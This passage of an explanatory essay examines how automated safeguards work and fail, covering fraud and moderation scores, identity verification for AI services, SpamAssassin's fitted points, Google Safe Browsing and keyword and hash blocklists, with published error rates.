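Only part of the database cluster had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce a good or a bad file. The network kept recovering and failing, and the engineers initially suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the rebuilds. By 14:30 they had restored an older file and most traffic was flowing, and by 17:06 all services were back to normal. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Most users could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard during the outage, so some customers may have been unable to turn off a rule that was blocking their visitors.

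Cloudflare's email filter also temporarily lost a source of address reputations. It caught spam less accurately, although Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

This incident came from a fault in the system that kept the model up to date, not from the model misclassifying anyone. Customers who used the score also depended on that system. In response, Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add more ways to switch features off quickly.

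Missing scores can also make a safeguard too permissive. OpenAI's moderation model cannot judge images for some categories, including sexual content involving minors. OpenAI says the model returns a score of 0 for these categories when a developer submits an image without text. A rule that blocks images with high scores for sexual content involving minors would therefore never block an image submitted without text.

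### Testing the score separately

Defenders of these rules can answer that the score is a single module, which engineers can log, test and replace without touching the rest of the safeguard. Stripe's tools support much of this. *Transaction risk prevention* shows a sample record for a blocked payment, with the reason, the risk level and, on some plans, the score. The score in the example is 92, so a merchant can see that a threshold of 95 would have let the payment through. Stripe also provides test cards that always produce the highest risk level, which let her test the blocking rule without involving the model. She can try a new rule on recent payments, or run it in a mode that only reports what it would have done. A language model that refuses a request while writing its answer has no such boundary between the score and the rule.

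Even if the model passes these tests, the merchant still needs error rates at her threshold, on payments like hers, to know whether it recognises stolen cards. Stripe has published such figures for a separate product that screens purchases on cards its customers issue. At the setting that favours fraud prevention, only 10–15% of flagged charges were fraudulent, and the tool caught 25–30% of fraud by volume. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a summary measure for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This is less useful for choosing a threshold because it doesn't show how many harmless messages a given threshold would flag. The tests behind these figures also date from the model's release in September 2024.

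The vendor must also identify the model version behind each score, or nobody can tell whether a changed decision came from the customer or the model. Stripe's sample record doesn't include a version. Cloudflare used to release numbered models and notify customers before a new one became the default. It now retrains more often and tells customers to review their rules periodically, because the scores can shift. But a model that stays fixed may miss new kinds of attack. Sift decided against letting customers choose when to upgrade because they would face constant small migrations.

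Customers who know when the model changes can keep a set of harmless examples, score it again after each update and count how many cross the threshold. When Shire and Kim used stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold, the false-positive rate returned to its target in all nine tests of their first phase, without any new labels. To measure how many harmful prompts the classifier misses, customers also need examples reliably labelled as harmful.

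## Identity checks

Identity checks turn several learned scores into a single pass or fail. The rule that customers see requires a valid government document and a selfie that matches it. Whether a passport counts as valid or a selfie as a match depends mostly on software that an outside company supplies and keeps adjusting.

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Verification unlocked its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's trade-press article *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. In February 2026 the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, since renamed Daybreak Access, a programme for people whose security work its safeguards would otherwise tend to block. Anthropic started checking some Claude users in April 2026. Both developers use Persona for identity checks.

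A model's output may determine who has to show an identity document. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes a spokesperson who said the checks apply where activity "indicates potentially fraudulent or abusive behavior". Anthropic also mentions routine integrity checks and access to certain capabilities as reasons for verification. OpenAI says more about the models involved. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor for suspicious cyber activity. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI told developers that if its measures had restricted their accounts, they could regain access by joining the programme. ChatGPT also predicts users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and when they use it. An adult whom this system mistakes for a teenager can verify her age to remove the teen protections,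 as OpenAI explains, so a prediction error can lead to a request for proof of age.

### What customers can read

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets much the same document requirements as Anthropic does, and applicants can check most of them themselves. OpenAI accepts a residence permit but not a Social Security card. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which a simple lookup could enforce. Businesses may also go through "compliance or risk screening", which OpenAI doesn't explain.

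Rejected applicants learn much less. OpenAI lists common reasons for failure, such as a blurry document or a portrait that doesn't match the selfie, but gives no further details about a specific decision. Its results "cannot be manually overridden". Applicants can retry or appeal only if OpenAI's notice or the product offers that option. OpenAI allowed neither for the cyber programme in August 2026, but it now lets some applicants try again. Anthropic allows several attempts and then refers customers to a help form. Its staff can view the records in Persona's system when reviewing an appeal.

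A valid passport isn't enough to get into OpenAI's cyber programme, because OpenAI also weighs risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These all call for judgment. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports passing Persona's check and then seeing a message that their identity couldn't be verified "or your account is ineligible". If the report is accurate, the user couldn't tell from the message whether a score, a document or an eligibility rule was responsible.

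### How separate checks become one verdict

Persona's *Government ID Verification configurations* describes how Persona combines the checks. A company that uses Persona chooses which checks to run and which to require. If a required check fails, the attempt fails. The other checks still run and Persona logs their results, but they don't change the outcome. Anyone with the list of required checks could read the rule that decides whether an applicant passes.

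The checks themselves are harder to interpret. Persona's *Verification Checks* states that beta checks "may be constantly tuned by Persona with different thresholds". If a company required a beta check, the same photograph could pass one week and fail the next without any change to the company's settings. Persona chooses the default requirements based on what its customers commonly need. Some companies leave the configuration entirely to Persona's staff and can't edit it.

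In February 2026, security researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's front-end code on the open internet. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they counted 269 distinct verification checks. These included searches for "adverse media", meaning unfavourable news coverage, in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. They also found that Persona assigned risk and similarity scores to users' information.

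Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that the 269 checks are options and that a client might not need all of them. This fits how Persona's settings work, and an age check for a social network needs less than a background check on an employee. An outsider can therefore infer little from the number about what happens to a Claude user, and would need Anthropic's list of required checks and their thresholds. Anthropic's help page has no such list, and OpenAI's support staff do not give details about the checks behind a cyber applicant's result.

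Stripe, which sells a competing service called Identity, discloses more about its methods. Its *Verification checks* says that Stripe judges documents using "AI models, automated heuristic analysis and manual reviewers" (heuristics are rules of thumb). The table shows the steps that identity services commonly combine, though an AI developer may not use them all.

| Step | Question | What produces the answer |
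| --- | --- | --- |
| Image capture and text reading | Is the picture usable, and what is written on the document? | Learned score, plus a fixed comparison of text and barcode |
| Document authenticity | Is the document genuine? | Learned score, lookup of known fakes and human judgment |
| Face comparison | Do the portrait and the selfie show the same person? | Learned score |
| Liveness detection | Is a real person in front of the camera? | Learned score |
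| Database and watchlist matching | Does the applicant appear in a record or on a list? | Lookup, with tuned settings for near matches of names and a learned score for faces |
| Fraud signals | Does anything else about the attempt look suspicious? | Lookups and scores, in a mix that vendors rarely disclose |
| Manual review | What should happen in an unclear case? | Human judgment |

### Reading the document and judging whether it is real

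Stripe's models help the applicant take a sharp picture and warn her if it is illegible. If the document has a barcode, Stripe decodes it and compares the result with the printed text. This comparison is the closest thing to a plain rule in identity checking, because anyone can see why a printed birth year of 1990 and a barcode birth year of 1980 indicate a problem.

The comparison still depends on software that reads the print correctly, and Stripe can't extract fields written in Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic and several other scripts. A developer describes a related problem with Persona's check in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The developer submitted a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name, got an "Identity Mismatch" and could not try again with a passport. If that account is right, the name-matching rule rejected the developer because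 the fields on the card and the account were in different scripts.

A check may also not run at all. Persona marks its barcode check as "not applicable" when the company doesn't require the back of the card. An applicant can then pass with fewer checks than she might assume.

Stripe looks for forgeries by comparing document images with a frequently updated database of known fraudulent templates. Like the hash databases Anthropic uses for abuse images, this method can catch only what somebody has already recorded. Learned models and reviewers have to handle new fakes.

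The US Department of Homeland Security tested how well commercial products do this in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Microblink, which took part, reports in *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) that the testing took place between July 2025 and January 2026 and used more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states. A Homeland Security laboratory helped supply the fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the organisers' minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones.

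Microblink's system did best overall. It accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A system from Incode rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes. One anonymous system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake was more likely to pass than a genuine document.

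*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, allows an automated document check to accept at most 10% of fakes and reject at most 10% of genuine documents. The guidelines are written for US federal agencies, but other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. Microblink's results are within both limits, while Incode's exceed the limit for fakes. A developer that required customers to show "a valid passport" could use any of the seven systems without changing the wording of its rule.

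### Comparing the faces

Face-comparison software turns each of two pictures into a template, a compact set of numbers, and calculates how similar the templates are. According to a NIST conference presentation, the last step is to check whether this match score is above a threshold, which the system's owner sets "to implement a policy". The score is learned, while the threshold reflects how the owner weighs false matches, which accept an impostor, against false non-matches, which reject the document's rightful holder.

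NIST has tested this software for years on collections of existing photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers the March 2026 results. Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms by then. The algorithm ranked 112th on border-crossing photos failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that accepted one impostor pair in a million. Temoshok and colleagues set much looser requirements, allowing up to one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100. The 112th algorithm would probably meet both if its threshold were loosened to allow one false match in 10,000.

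Selfies and the small portraits on driving licences make the task harder. In the Homeland Security rally, 1,632 volunteers took selfies on consumer smartphones, and 16 systems compared the selfies with the volunteers' documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports. Three of the 16 rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Some systems failed before comparing anything because they couldn't crop the portrait out of the document.

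The rally also distinguished random impostors from those who were demographically similar to the document's owner. The median system produced 11 times as many false matches for similar impostors as for random ones, and only seven of the 16 systems kept this error acceptably low. Shufti, one of the five companies that met the goals, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by similar impostors, or one in 5,000. Its overall rate was below one in 10,000. The rate for similar impostors matters more for fraud, because someone misusing another person's document has good reason to choose one whose owner is of the same sex and a similar age.

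Vendors can struggle to choose a threshold that produces the error rate they want. Biometric Update reported that setting thresholds to a target false-match rate was a problem in most cases in an earlier round of Homeland Security tests. Upgrades can also change decisions even when the rule stays the same, as they do with fraud scores. For example, a new version of the identity company Entrust's face algorithm rose from 289th to 178th in one of NIST's categories, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

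### Checking for a live person

A face comparison can't distinguish a person from a good photograph of that person. Liveness detection, which specialists call presentation attack detection, checks for printed pictures, masks and similar substitutes. Active systems require the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn her head. Passive systems analyze an image or video that she has already taken.

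Howard, Plesh and colleagues, working for Homeland Security and the contractor SAIC, tested nine commercial passive systems in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026). In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took pictures of themselves on three models of smartphone. Staff guided some of them under office lighting or in near darkness. In a third condition, an app took the picture automatically in good light, as many real services do. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine people. The table gives the share of genuine people that four of the systems actually rejected, each on the phone where it performed worst.

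| System | Office light, staff present | Good light, automatic capture | Low light, staff present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| Systems below 3%, of all nine | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A client testing system C in a well-lit office would have found no problem, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Using a statistical model to average over systems, Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical system that rejects 1.4% of people in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Anthropic's advice to customers who fail the check includes retaking the photo in better lighting, and these results suggest that this is good advice. They also mean that, in practice, passing the condition "a live person must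 take the selfie" depends partly on the lighting and the phone.

Howard and colleagues measured only how often the systems rejected genuine people, so a system that accepted everyone, including anyone wearing a mask, would have scored perfectly. The Homeland Security rally later measured both false rejections and missed attacks, on six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met at least the minimum standard for accepting genuine people, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine people and missed 1.7% of attacks.

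Among the active systems, one from Identy.io stopped every attack in the test. It rejected 6% of genuine people, slightly more than the 5% the organisers allowed. Good liveness detection exists, but an outsider who knows only that a service "checks for liveness" can't assume the service uses a good product.

### Names and faces on lists

Watchlist matching looks like the most rule-based step, because officials decide who goes on a sanctions list and the software only has to look up the applicant. According to a Persona customer case study, OpenAI screens millions of new sign-ups each month against international sanctions lists, and more than 99% go through automatically.

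The hard part is deciding what counts as the same person. Suppose a list contains an Ivan Petrov born in 1970, and an Ivan Petrov born in 1994 signs up. A rule that compares only names flags him, while one that also requires the same birth year lets him through. But the second rule would also let the listed man through if the list had his birth year wrong. Jake Brill, who led product for OpenAI's integrity team, describes having to decide whether to use exact or partial name matches, which parts of a birth date should agree, and what to do when the date is missing.

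While OpenAI was evaluating the product, Persona helped it adjust these settings and reduced the number of hits by over 40%. Both companies present this as a way to keep false positives low, and it probably removed many of them, since so many people share names. But the case study doesn't include the number of sanctioned people the new settings miss. Many of the lists are public, and the matching may be fully deterministic and involve no model, but the outcome still depends on tuned judgments that only the two companies can see.

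Matching faces against a list uses the learned score again and multiplies its errors. Gioino reports that the files researchers found in February 2026 showed that Persona used facial recognition to check faces against watchlists. Song denied that the company links faces to law enforcement databases. The verification pages of Anthropic and OpenAI don't indicate whether either company uses such searches.

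An invented example shows how quickly the errors add up. Suppose that software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, ten times better than NIST requires for comparing a selfie with a document. A service compares each applicant with 10,000 listed faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

**1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.**

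If 100,000 people applied and ten were on the list, about 9,500 of the others would trigger a false alarm. Even if the software recognised all ten, it would flag about 950 unlisted people for every listed one. At one false match in 10,000, NIST's limit for single comparisons, each applicant's chance of a false alarm would rise to 63%.

Real comparisons aren't independent, since some faces resemble many others and a list may consist largely of one demographic group. The exact figure would differ, but a long list still needs a far stricter threshold than a single comparison. Temoshok and colleagues set a separate limit of one false alarm per 1,000 searches. With 10,000 faces on the list, that allows roughly one false match per ten million comparisons. At a threshold that strict, the system will also miss more people who are on the list.

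Temoshok and colleagues say that an identity service must not turn anyone away because of a search match alone. A human reviewer must first confirm that the match isn't false, as it could be with twins.

### Fraud signals and reviewers

Fraud against identity checks ranges from altered documents to genuine ones used by the wrong person, and Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers increasingly use generative AI to forge images and video. Vendors therefore check more than the document and the face. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's cyber programme also considers "trust signals such as device health". That term covers both simple rules, such as rejecting a device with an outdated operating system, and scores produced by a model.

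Persona divides its checks according to what the applicant should do next. If the picture is blurry, it shows the applicant a hint for taking a better one. It classes other failures as possible fraud, for example when the portrait and the selfie don't match or the document comes from a country that the client has excluded. Vendors have a reason not to explain fraud failures in detail, since an explanation would also help forgers. As a result, honest applicants with a bad score can't tell which part of their submission to correct.

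Human reviewers take part at several points. Stripe uses them to judge documents, and OpenAI can send sign-ups to manual review after the sanctions screening. Temoshok and colleagues require training and yearly reassessment for staff who compare faces, including practice with relatives and lookalikes. A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes, but two reviewers may disagree about the same pair of pictures. When OpenAI's support staff tell an applicant that they can't override a result, it means that nobody she can reach will change it, but a human may still have been involved in the decision.

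### Error rates of complete systems

Each required check gives a genuine applicant another chance to fail. If 3% of genuine applicants failed the document check, 1% the face comparison and 3% the liveness test, and these failures were independent, about 93% (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.97) would pass all three. The service would reject about 7% of genuine applicants, more than twice the rate of any single check.

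The US General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, tested complete systems. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,991 people who tried five commercial products on their own phones, in their own surroundings, between August 2023 and April 2024. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the last rejected 53.1%. Participants did not learn whether they had passed. Real applicants who learn that they failed can often try again, so the share who end up locked out should be lower than these rates. The products may also have improved since then.

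One of the five systems rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its overall error rate and sampling variation could explain. Another had an unusually low rejection rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. NIST's guidelines now limit such differences for face comparison. If the software fails to match 0.6% of all pairs of images that show the same person, its failure rate for any one group must not exceed 0.75%. The service must also use the same threshold for everyone.

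These tests use false names for the products, so outsiders can't tell which figures, if any, apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers. Persona's clients can at least log which checks failed and look at individual cases. Errors can also come from the process around the checks. In 2026, OpenAI corrected what it called a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts in the cyber programme. It apologised and invited the account owners to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. The help page doesn't explain what went wrong. Since OpenAI withdrew people's access, the faulty process had probably let them through without a proper check.

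Even an error-free identity check would establish only who a customer is, which is useful for enforcing bans and tracing abuse but does not show what she intends to do. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. For this reason, classifiers still screen requests from customers who have passed every check in the cyber programme, and OpenAI warns these customers that it may block a request that looks high-risk or too ambiguous.

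## Word lists, text patterns and blocklists

Of all safeguards, lists look the most like plain rules. What a person can learn from reading a list depends on how the program matches items against its entries and on who or what wrote those entries.

### Exact and near matching

The simplest word filter looks for one exact string, such as "password". A regular expression is a short pattern that can match many strings. For example, `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}` matches four digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and two more digits. It matches the date 2026-12-05, but it also matches 2026-99-99, which isn't a date, and misses "5 December 2026".

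A regular expression either matches a text or doesn't. Near matching accepts anything close enough to an entry, so it needs a measure of distance and a limit. One common measure counts the single-character additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one word into another. "Pasword" is one change away from "password", and "pa55word" is two. A filter that allows two changes catches both, but it also catches "passport", which is two changes away. The word list doesn't determine the limit, so someone has to choose it or fit it to data. Some filters instead compare meanings using numbers from a trained language model, so the matching is learned even if a person typed every entry.

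Regular expressions are precise, but programmers often struggle with them. For *Regexes are Hard* (2019), Michael, Donohue and colleagues surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17. The developers found regular expressions hard to read, search for, validate and document, and most didn't know about the serious security risks they can create. In *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension* (2017), Chapman, Wang and Stolee tested 180 participants on pairs of patterns that match the same strings but are written differently. Some ways of writing a pattern were easier to understand than others, so part of the difficulty lies in the notation. A reader also has to know which software will run the pattern. Davis and colleagues found in 2019 that about 15% of the regular expressions they tested behaved differently in different programming languages.

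A pattern can also fail because checking text against it takes too much computation. In July 2019, Cloudflare added a new regular expression, not learned from data, to its firewall. Comparing it with ordinary web traffic took so many steps that it used up the processors across the company's network and took many websites offline for about half an hour.

### Written tests with fitted points

Outsiders can examine how the spam filter SpamAssassin combines hand-written tests with fitted points, because the software is free and its files are public. Many of the tests are regular expressions. Each test that matches an email adds or subtracts points, and by default the filter treats an email with a total of 5.0 or more as spam.

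Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* lists the points for each test. Most tests have four values. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Tools in the SpamAssassin masses folder*, the value that applies depends on whether the filter runs network tests, which look things up on other computers, and whether it uses a Bayes filter, a learned component that judges a message by how often its words appeared in earlier spam. For example, an email might match only three tests because it begins "Dear friend", has a subject line in capitals and mentions urgent business.

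| Test | Neither | Network tests | Bayes filter | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEAR_FRIEND | 2.683 | 2.604 | 1.801 | 2.577 |
| SUBJ_ALL_CAPS | 0.518 | 1.625 | 1.197 | 1.506 |
| URG_BIZ | 1.750 | 0.941 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Total | 4.951 | 5.170 | 3.566 | 4.656 |
| Decision | Allow | Spam | Allow | Allow |

The same email counts as spam in only one of the four set-ups. In the last two columns, the Bayes filter would normally change the total as well. With both features on, a neutral Bayes result adds 0.8, which raises the total to 5.456, so the email counts as spam. If the Bayes result strongly indicates a legitimate message, it subtracts 1.9 and the total falls to 2.756.

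A reader of the file who knows which tests matched can do these sums, predict the decision and see how much each test contributed. To find out what makes a test match, she needs the separate files that hold the patterns. Even with those, she couldn't work out why urgent business is worth 1.750 points in one column and 0.573 in another, or why a test called BILLION_DOLLARS is worth 0.001 in the first column and 1.451 in the second.

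These differences arise because an algorithm set the points for all the tests together. According to Apache SpamAssassin, each test affects how many points every other test should get. For example, if two tests tend to match the same emails, the algorithm can give most of the points to one of them. A test's own record is therefore a weak guide to its points. In a discussion among Apache SpamAssassin's developers, Daniel Quinlan said that statistics such as how often a test matches correlate with the points the algorithm gives it, but that the correlations "are not all that high, unfortunately".

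### Where the points came from

Up to version 3.0.0, Apache SpamAssassin chose the points with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of points on sorted mail, keeps those that make the fewest errors, and combines and alters them to produce the next sets. Henry Stern then wrote a faster replacement, a perceptron, which is a one-layer neural network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. SpamAssassin does the same calculation when it adds up points, so the weights the perceptron learned could become the points in the file after rescaling.

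According to Apache SpamAssassin's rescoring instructions, the developers returned to the genetic algorithm because the perceptron "acted up" while they were preparing version 3.3.0. Debian's copy of the version 4.0.2 source code still includes the genetic program, but the opening comment in the score file credits a perceptron. Anyone who relied on that comment to trace the scores would probably name the wrong algorithm.

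People restrict the scores the algorithm can set. Apache SpamAssassin's *The SpamAssassin Challenge* reports that in version 3.2.0 the algorithm could change the scores of 590 tests, while people had locked the scores of another 70. A test meant to catch spam must have a positive score, because spammers would otherwise trigger it deliberately to make their mail look legitimate. No fitted score should exceed 5.0, so that a single test can't mark an email as spam by itself. Tests that match fewer than 0.01% of messages get a score of zero, because there is too little data to estimate a better one.

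The person running the program also has some discretion over the learned scores. Apache SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* suggests stopping a run and starting again with other settings if the error rates look bad. In the rescoring for version 3.3.0, the program gave 4.495 points to messages the Bayes filter rated most likely to be spam. The developer running it reduced this to 3.8, and the score file now has 3.5 for the same set-up.

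The fitting also depends on whose mail the developers have. About seven volunteers supplied roughly a million hand-sorted emails, under what the rescoring instructions call "largely a trust system". Apache SpamAssassin's 2009 developer discussion, *generate new scores for 3.3.0 release*, lists each contributor's submissions. Two contributors accounted for about 93% of the spam records, so the developer running the program used only a sample from each.

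One participant noticed that the program had given rather high trial scores to three tests that wrongly matched 90%, 52% and 44% of a Japanese user's legitimate mail. The program had too few Japanese messages to detect the problem. Developers changed the tests, and two days later none of the three matched any of that user's legitimate mail. The error came from the data, but people could find it by looking at individual tests and fix it without refitting anything.

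In a trial included in the same discussion, SpamAssassin's text patterns alone, without network tests or the Bayes filter, missed 18.47% of spam and flagged 0.93% of legitimate mail. With network tests, SpamAssassin missed 1.28% and flagged 0.21%. Adding the Bayes filter as well lowered these rates slightly, to 1.26% and 0.15%. Many of the network tests look up a sender or a link on a blocklist that an outside organisation maintains, so much of SpamAssassin's accuracy came from lists whose entries are not in its own files.

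### A blocklist that trained its own classifier

People compile some blocklists. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) examines three free lists of dangerous web domains that specialists maintain with help from a community. PhishTank's users submit and verify phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. In June 2009, verification took a median of more than 50 hours, but most phishing pages were online for less than a day.

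Google needed a faster method for Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome, Firefox and Safari use to warn people about dangerous pages. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the classifier that Google switched on in November 2008. Each day the company collected about five million addresses from spam in Gmail and about 1,000 reports from users. Software examined each page's address, content and server location, and a trained model estimated the probability that the page was phishing. If the probability exceeded 0.5, the system added the page to the blocklist automatically, unless the page was popular, in which case a person checked it first. The median time from receiving an address to scoring it was 76 seconds.

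Google retrained the model every day on about ten million examples from the previous three months. Nobody could label that many pages by hand, so Google used the blocklist itself to label pages on the list as phishing and all others as harmless.

Whittaker and colleagues trained a model on data from April to July 2009 and tested it on pages from August. It caught 15,585 of 16,967 phishing pages, or 91.9%. It wrongly flagged 166 of about 1.5 million harmless pages, roughly one in 9,000. Because only 1.1% of the pages were phishing, about one in 95 flagged pages was still harmless. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one in ten flagged pages would have been harmless.

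These figures measure agreement with the blocklist, since the test labels came from it too. If the list and the model both missed a phishing page, the test counted it as a harmless page correctly let through. If an earlier version of the classifier had put a harmless page on the list and nobody had complained, flagging it again counted as a success. Whittaker and colleagues reduced the problem by taking the labels ten days after the test period ended, which left time for corrections to reach the list. They also cite an independent study by Sheng and colleagues, in which the list contained 97% of the phishing pages examined within two hours of an attack starting, which is good evidence that the classifier didn't miss much at the time.

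Training a classifier on its own output can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the model gives a bakery's login page a score of 0.6 and the system adds the page to the list. The next day's training treats the page as phishing, so the model gives higher scores to other small shops' pages that share its features. Some of those pages go onto the list, and the following day's model trains on them too.

Whittaker and colleagues acknowledge this risk. People at Google reviewed reported errors and user-submitted pages, which could break such a loop, but these reviews covered less than 1% of the system's input. Google also limited the training data to 150 addresses a week from any one domain, so that a single attack couldn't dominate it. In a public blog post, Google conceded that the list was "largely generated by our classifier" but said that "the chain doesn't make it that far". The classifier made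 few mistakes, Google corrected the reported ones, and the training could tolerate a few wrong labels for a while.

This answer is more convincing for false positives than for false negatives. A shop owner whose customers see a red warning has good reason to complain. A phishing page that isn't on the list produces no warning, so Google hears about it only if someone recognises the fraud and reports it. Until then, the training data may include the page as a harmless example.

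### How Google builds the list now

Safe Browsing still relies on learned components, some of which now run in the browser. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, studied Chrome's code over three years. Chrome downloads two trained models, one for a page's appearance and one for its content, and their thresholds. If either score is above its threshold, Chrome warns the user and reports the page to Google. Another classifier on Google's servers then decides whether to add the page to the blocklist, which also protects people who use other browsers. The researchers could analyze the part that runs in the browser, but they could not see how the server classifier decides.

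In May 2025, Google added a language model to this process. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), Chrome runs a small model on the user's computer when a page shows certain warning signs, such as trying to take control of the keyboard. The model reads the page and extracts signals such as its apparent purpose. For users who have turned on enhanced protection, Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing for a final verdict. Other users benefit later, when Google adds the newly found sites to its blocklists. Google runs the model on the user's computer partly because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a central list may be updated too late.

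Recent tests have found many gaps in Google's Safe Browsing list. In April 2023, Pourmohamad and colleagues put up test phishing sites that made no attempt to hide from Google's scanners. The list contained 10% of them after an hour and 51% after a week. *ReDence* (2026) describes a scam detector that found 4,042 confirmed malicious websites. Safe Browsing covered 16.3% of them, and three competing products covered between 15.2% and 20.1%. Because the sample includes only sites this detector found, coverage of all scam sites could be higher or lower.

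Safe Browsing also misses some kinds of scam more often than others. It covered 44.1% of the sites in *ReDence* that tried to steal login details but only 7.9% of those running other kinds of scam. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome's built-in detection consistently failed to block phishing sites without a login form. In 2009, 87% of the phishing pages in Google's training data had a password field, compared with 17.5% of the other pages. One would expect this pattern if the classifier had learned from the list to look for sites like those already on it. None of these studies tested that explanation, and scams without a login form may simply be harder to recognise.

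Outsiders can't browse the list to look for such gaps. According to Google's developer documentation, the list holds hashes computed from parts of the unsafe addresses, not the addresses themselves. Anyone can check only whether an address they already have is on the list.

### Lists around AI models

Some of the lists that AI developers and their customers use are easy to trace. A business that enters its own terms in Microsoft's word filter knows who wrote them and can ask why. Filters for personal data usually combine fixed rules with trained models. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, finds card numbers with a regular expression and then checks the digits with a fixed calculation. People's names follow no such pattern, so Presidio finds them with a trained language-processing model. Amazon's Bedrock service has a word filter that looks for exact matches. Customers can also add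 regular expressions to its personal-data filter, but the filter's ready-made categories rely on machine learning. A filter set to remove personal data can therefore use a fixed rule to detect a card number and a trained classifier to detect a name in the same sentence.

China requires AI providers to keep keyword lists. TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets a general minimum of 10,000 keywords. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks to "core socialist values" and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

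Inspectors can easily count the keywords, but the count is a poor measure of how well they work. The minimums for the individual risks add up to only 2,500, so a provider has a lot of freedom in choosing the other 7,500. It could reach the same total by employing experts, buying a list or generating spelling variants automatically. The document also provides for classification models.

Developers may block AI agents from visiting certain categories of websites. In August 2025, when Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that operates the Chrome browser, it blocked categories including financial services, adult content and pirated material. People can choose which categories to block, but the web is too large for them to sort every site by hand, and companies that sell site categories commonly use classifiers to assign them. An agent can then be blocked from opening a blog about household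 budgets because a classifier labeled it as finance.

The hash lists that Anthropic and other companies use to find known child sexual abuse material depend mostly on human labels. Analysts at organisations such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation decide whether an image belongs on the list. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. They need a limit on how different two codes can be and still count as a match, as near matching does for words.

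The hash function itself can be learned. In 2021, Apple proposed scanning photos with NeuralHash, which used a neural network to compute the hashes. Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different images with the same hash, and Apple later dropped the plan. Classifiers can also supply candidates for a hash list. If an analyst confirms an image that a classifier found, its hash can go on the list, which will then include more of the material that classifiers are good at finding. The analyst's check makes false positives less likely than with Google's automatic additions. But the law bars almost everyone else from looking at the images, so outsiders can't sample them to verify the labels.

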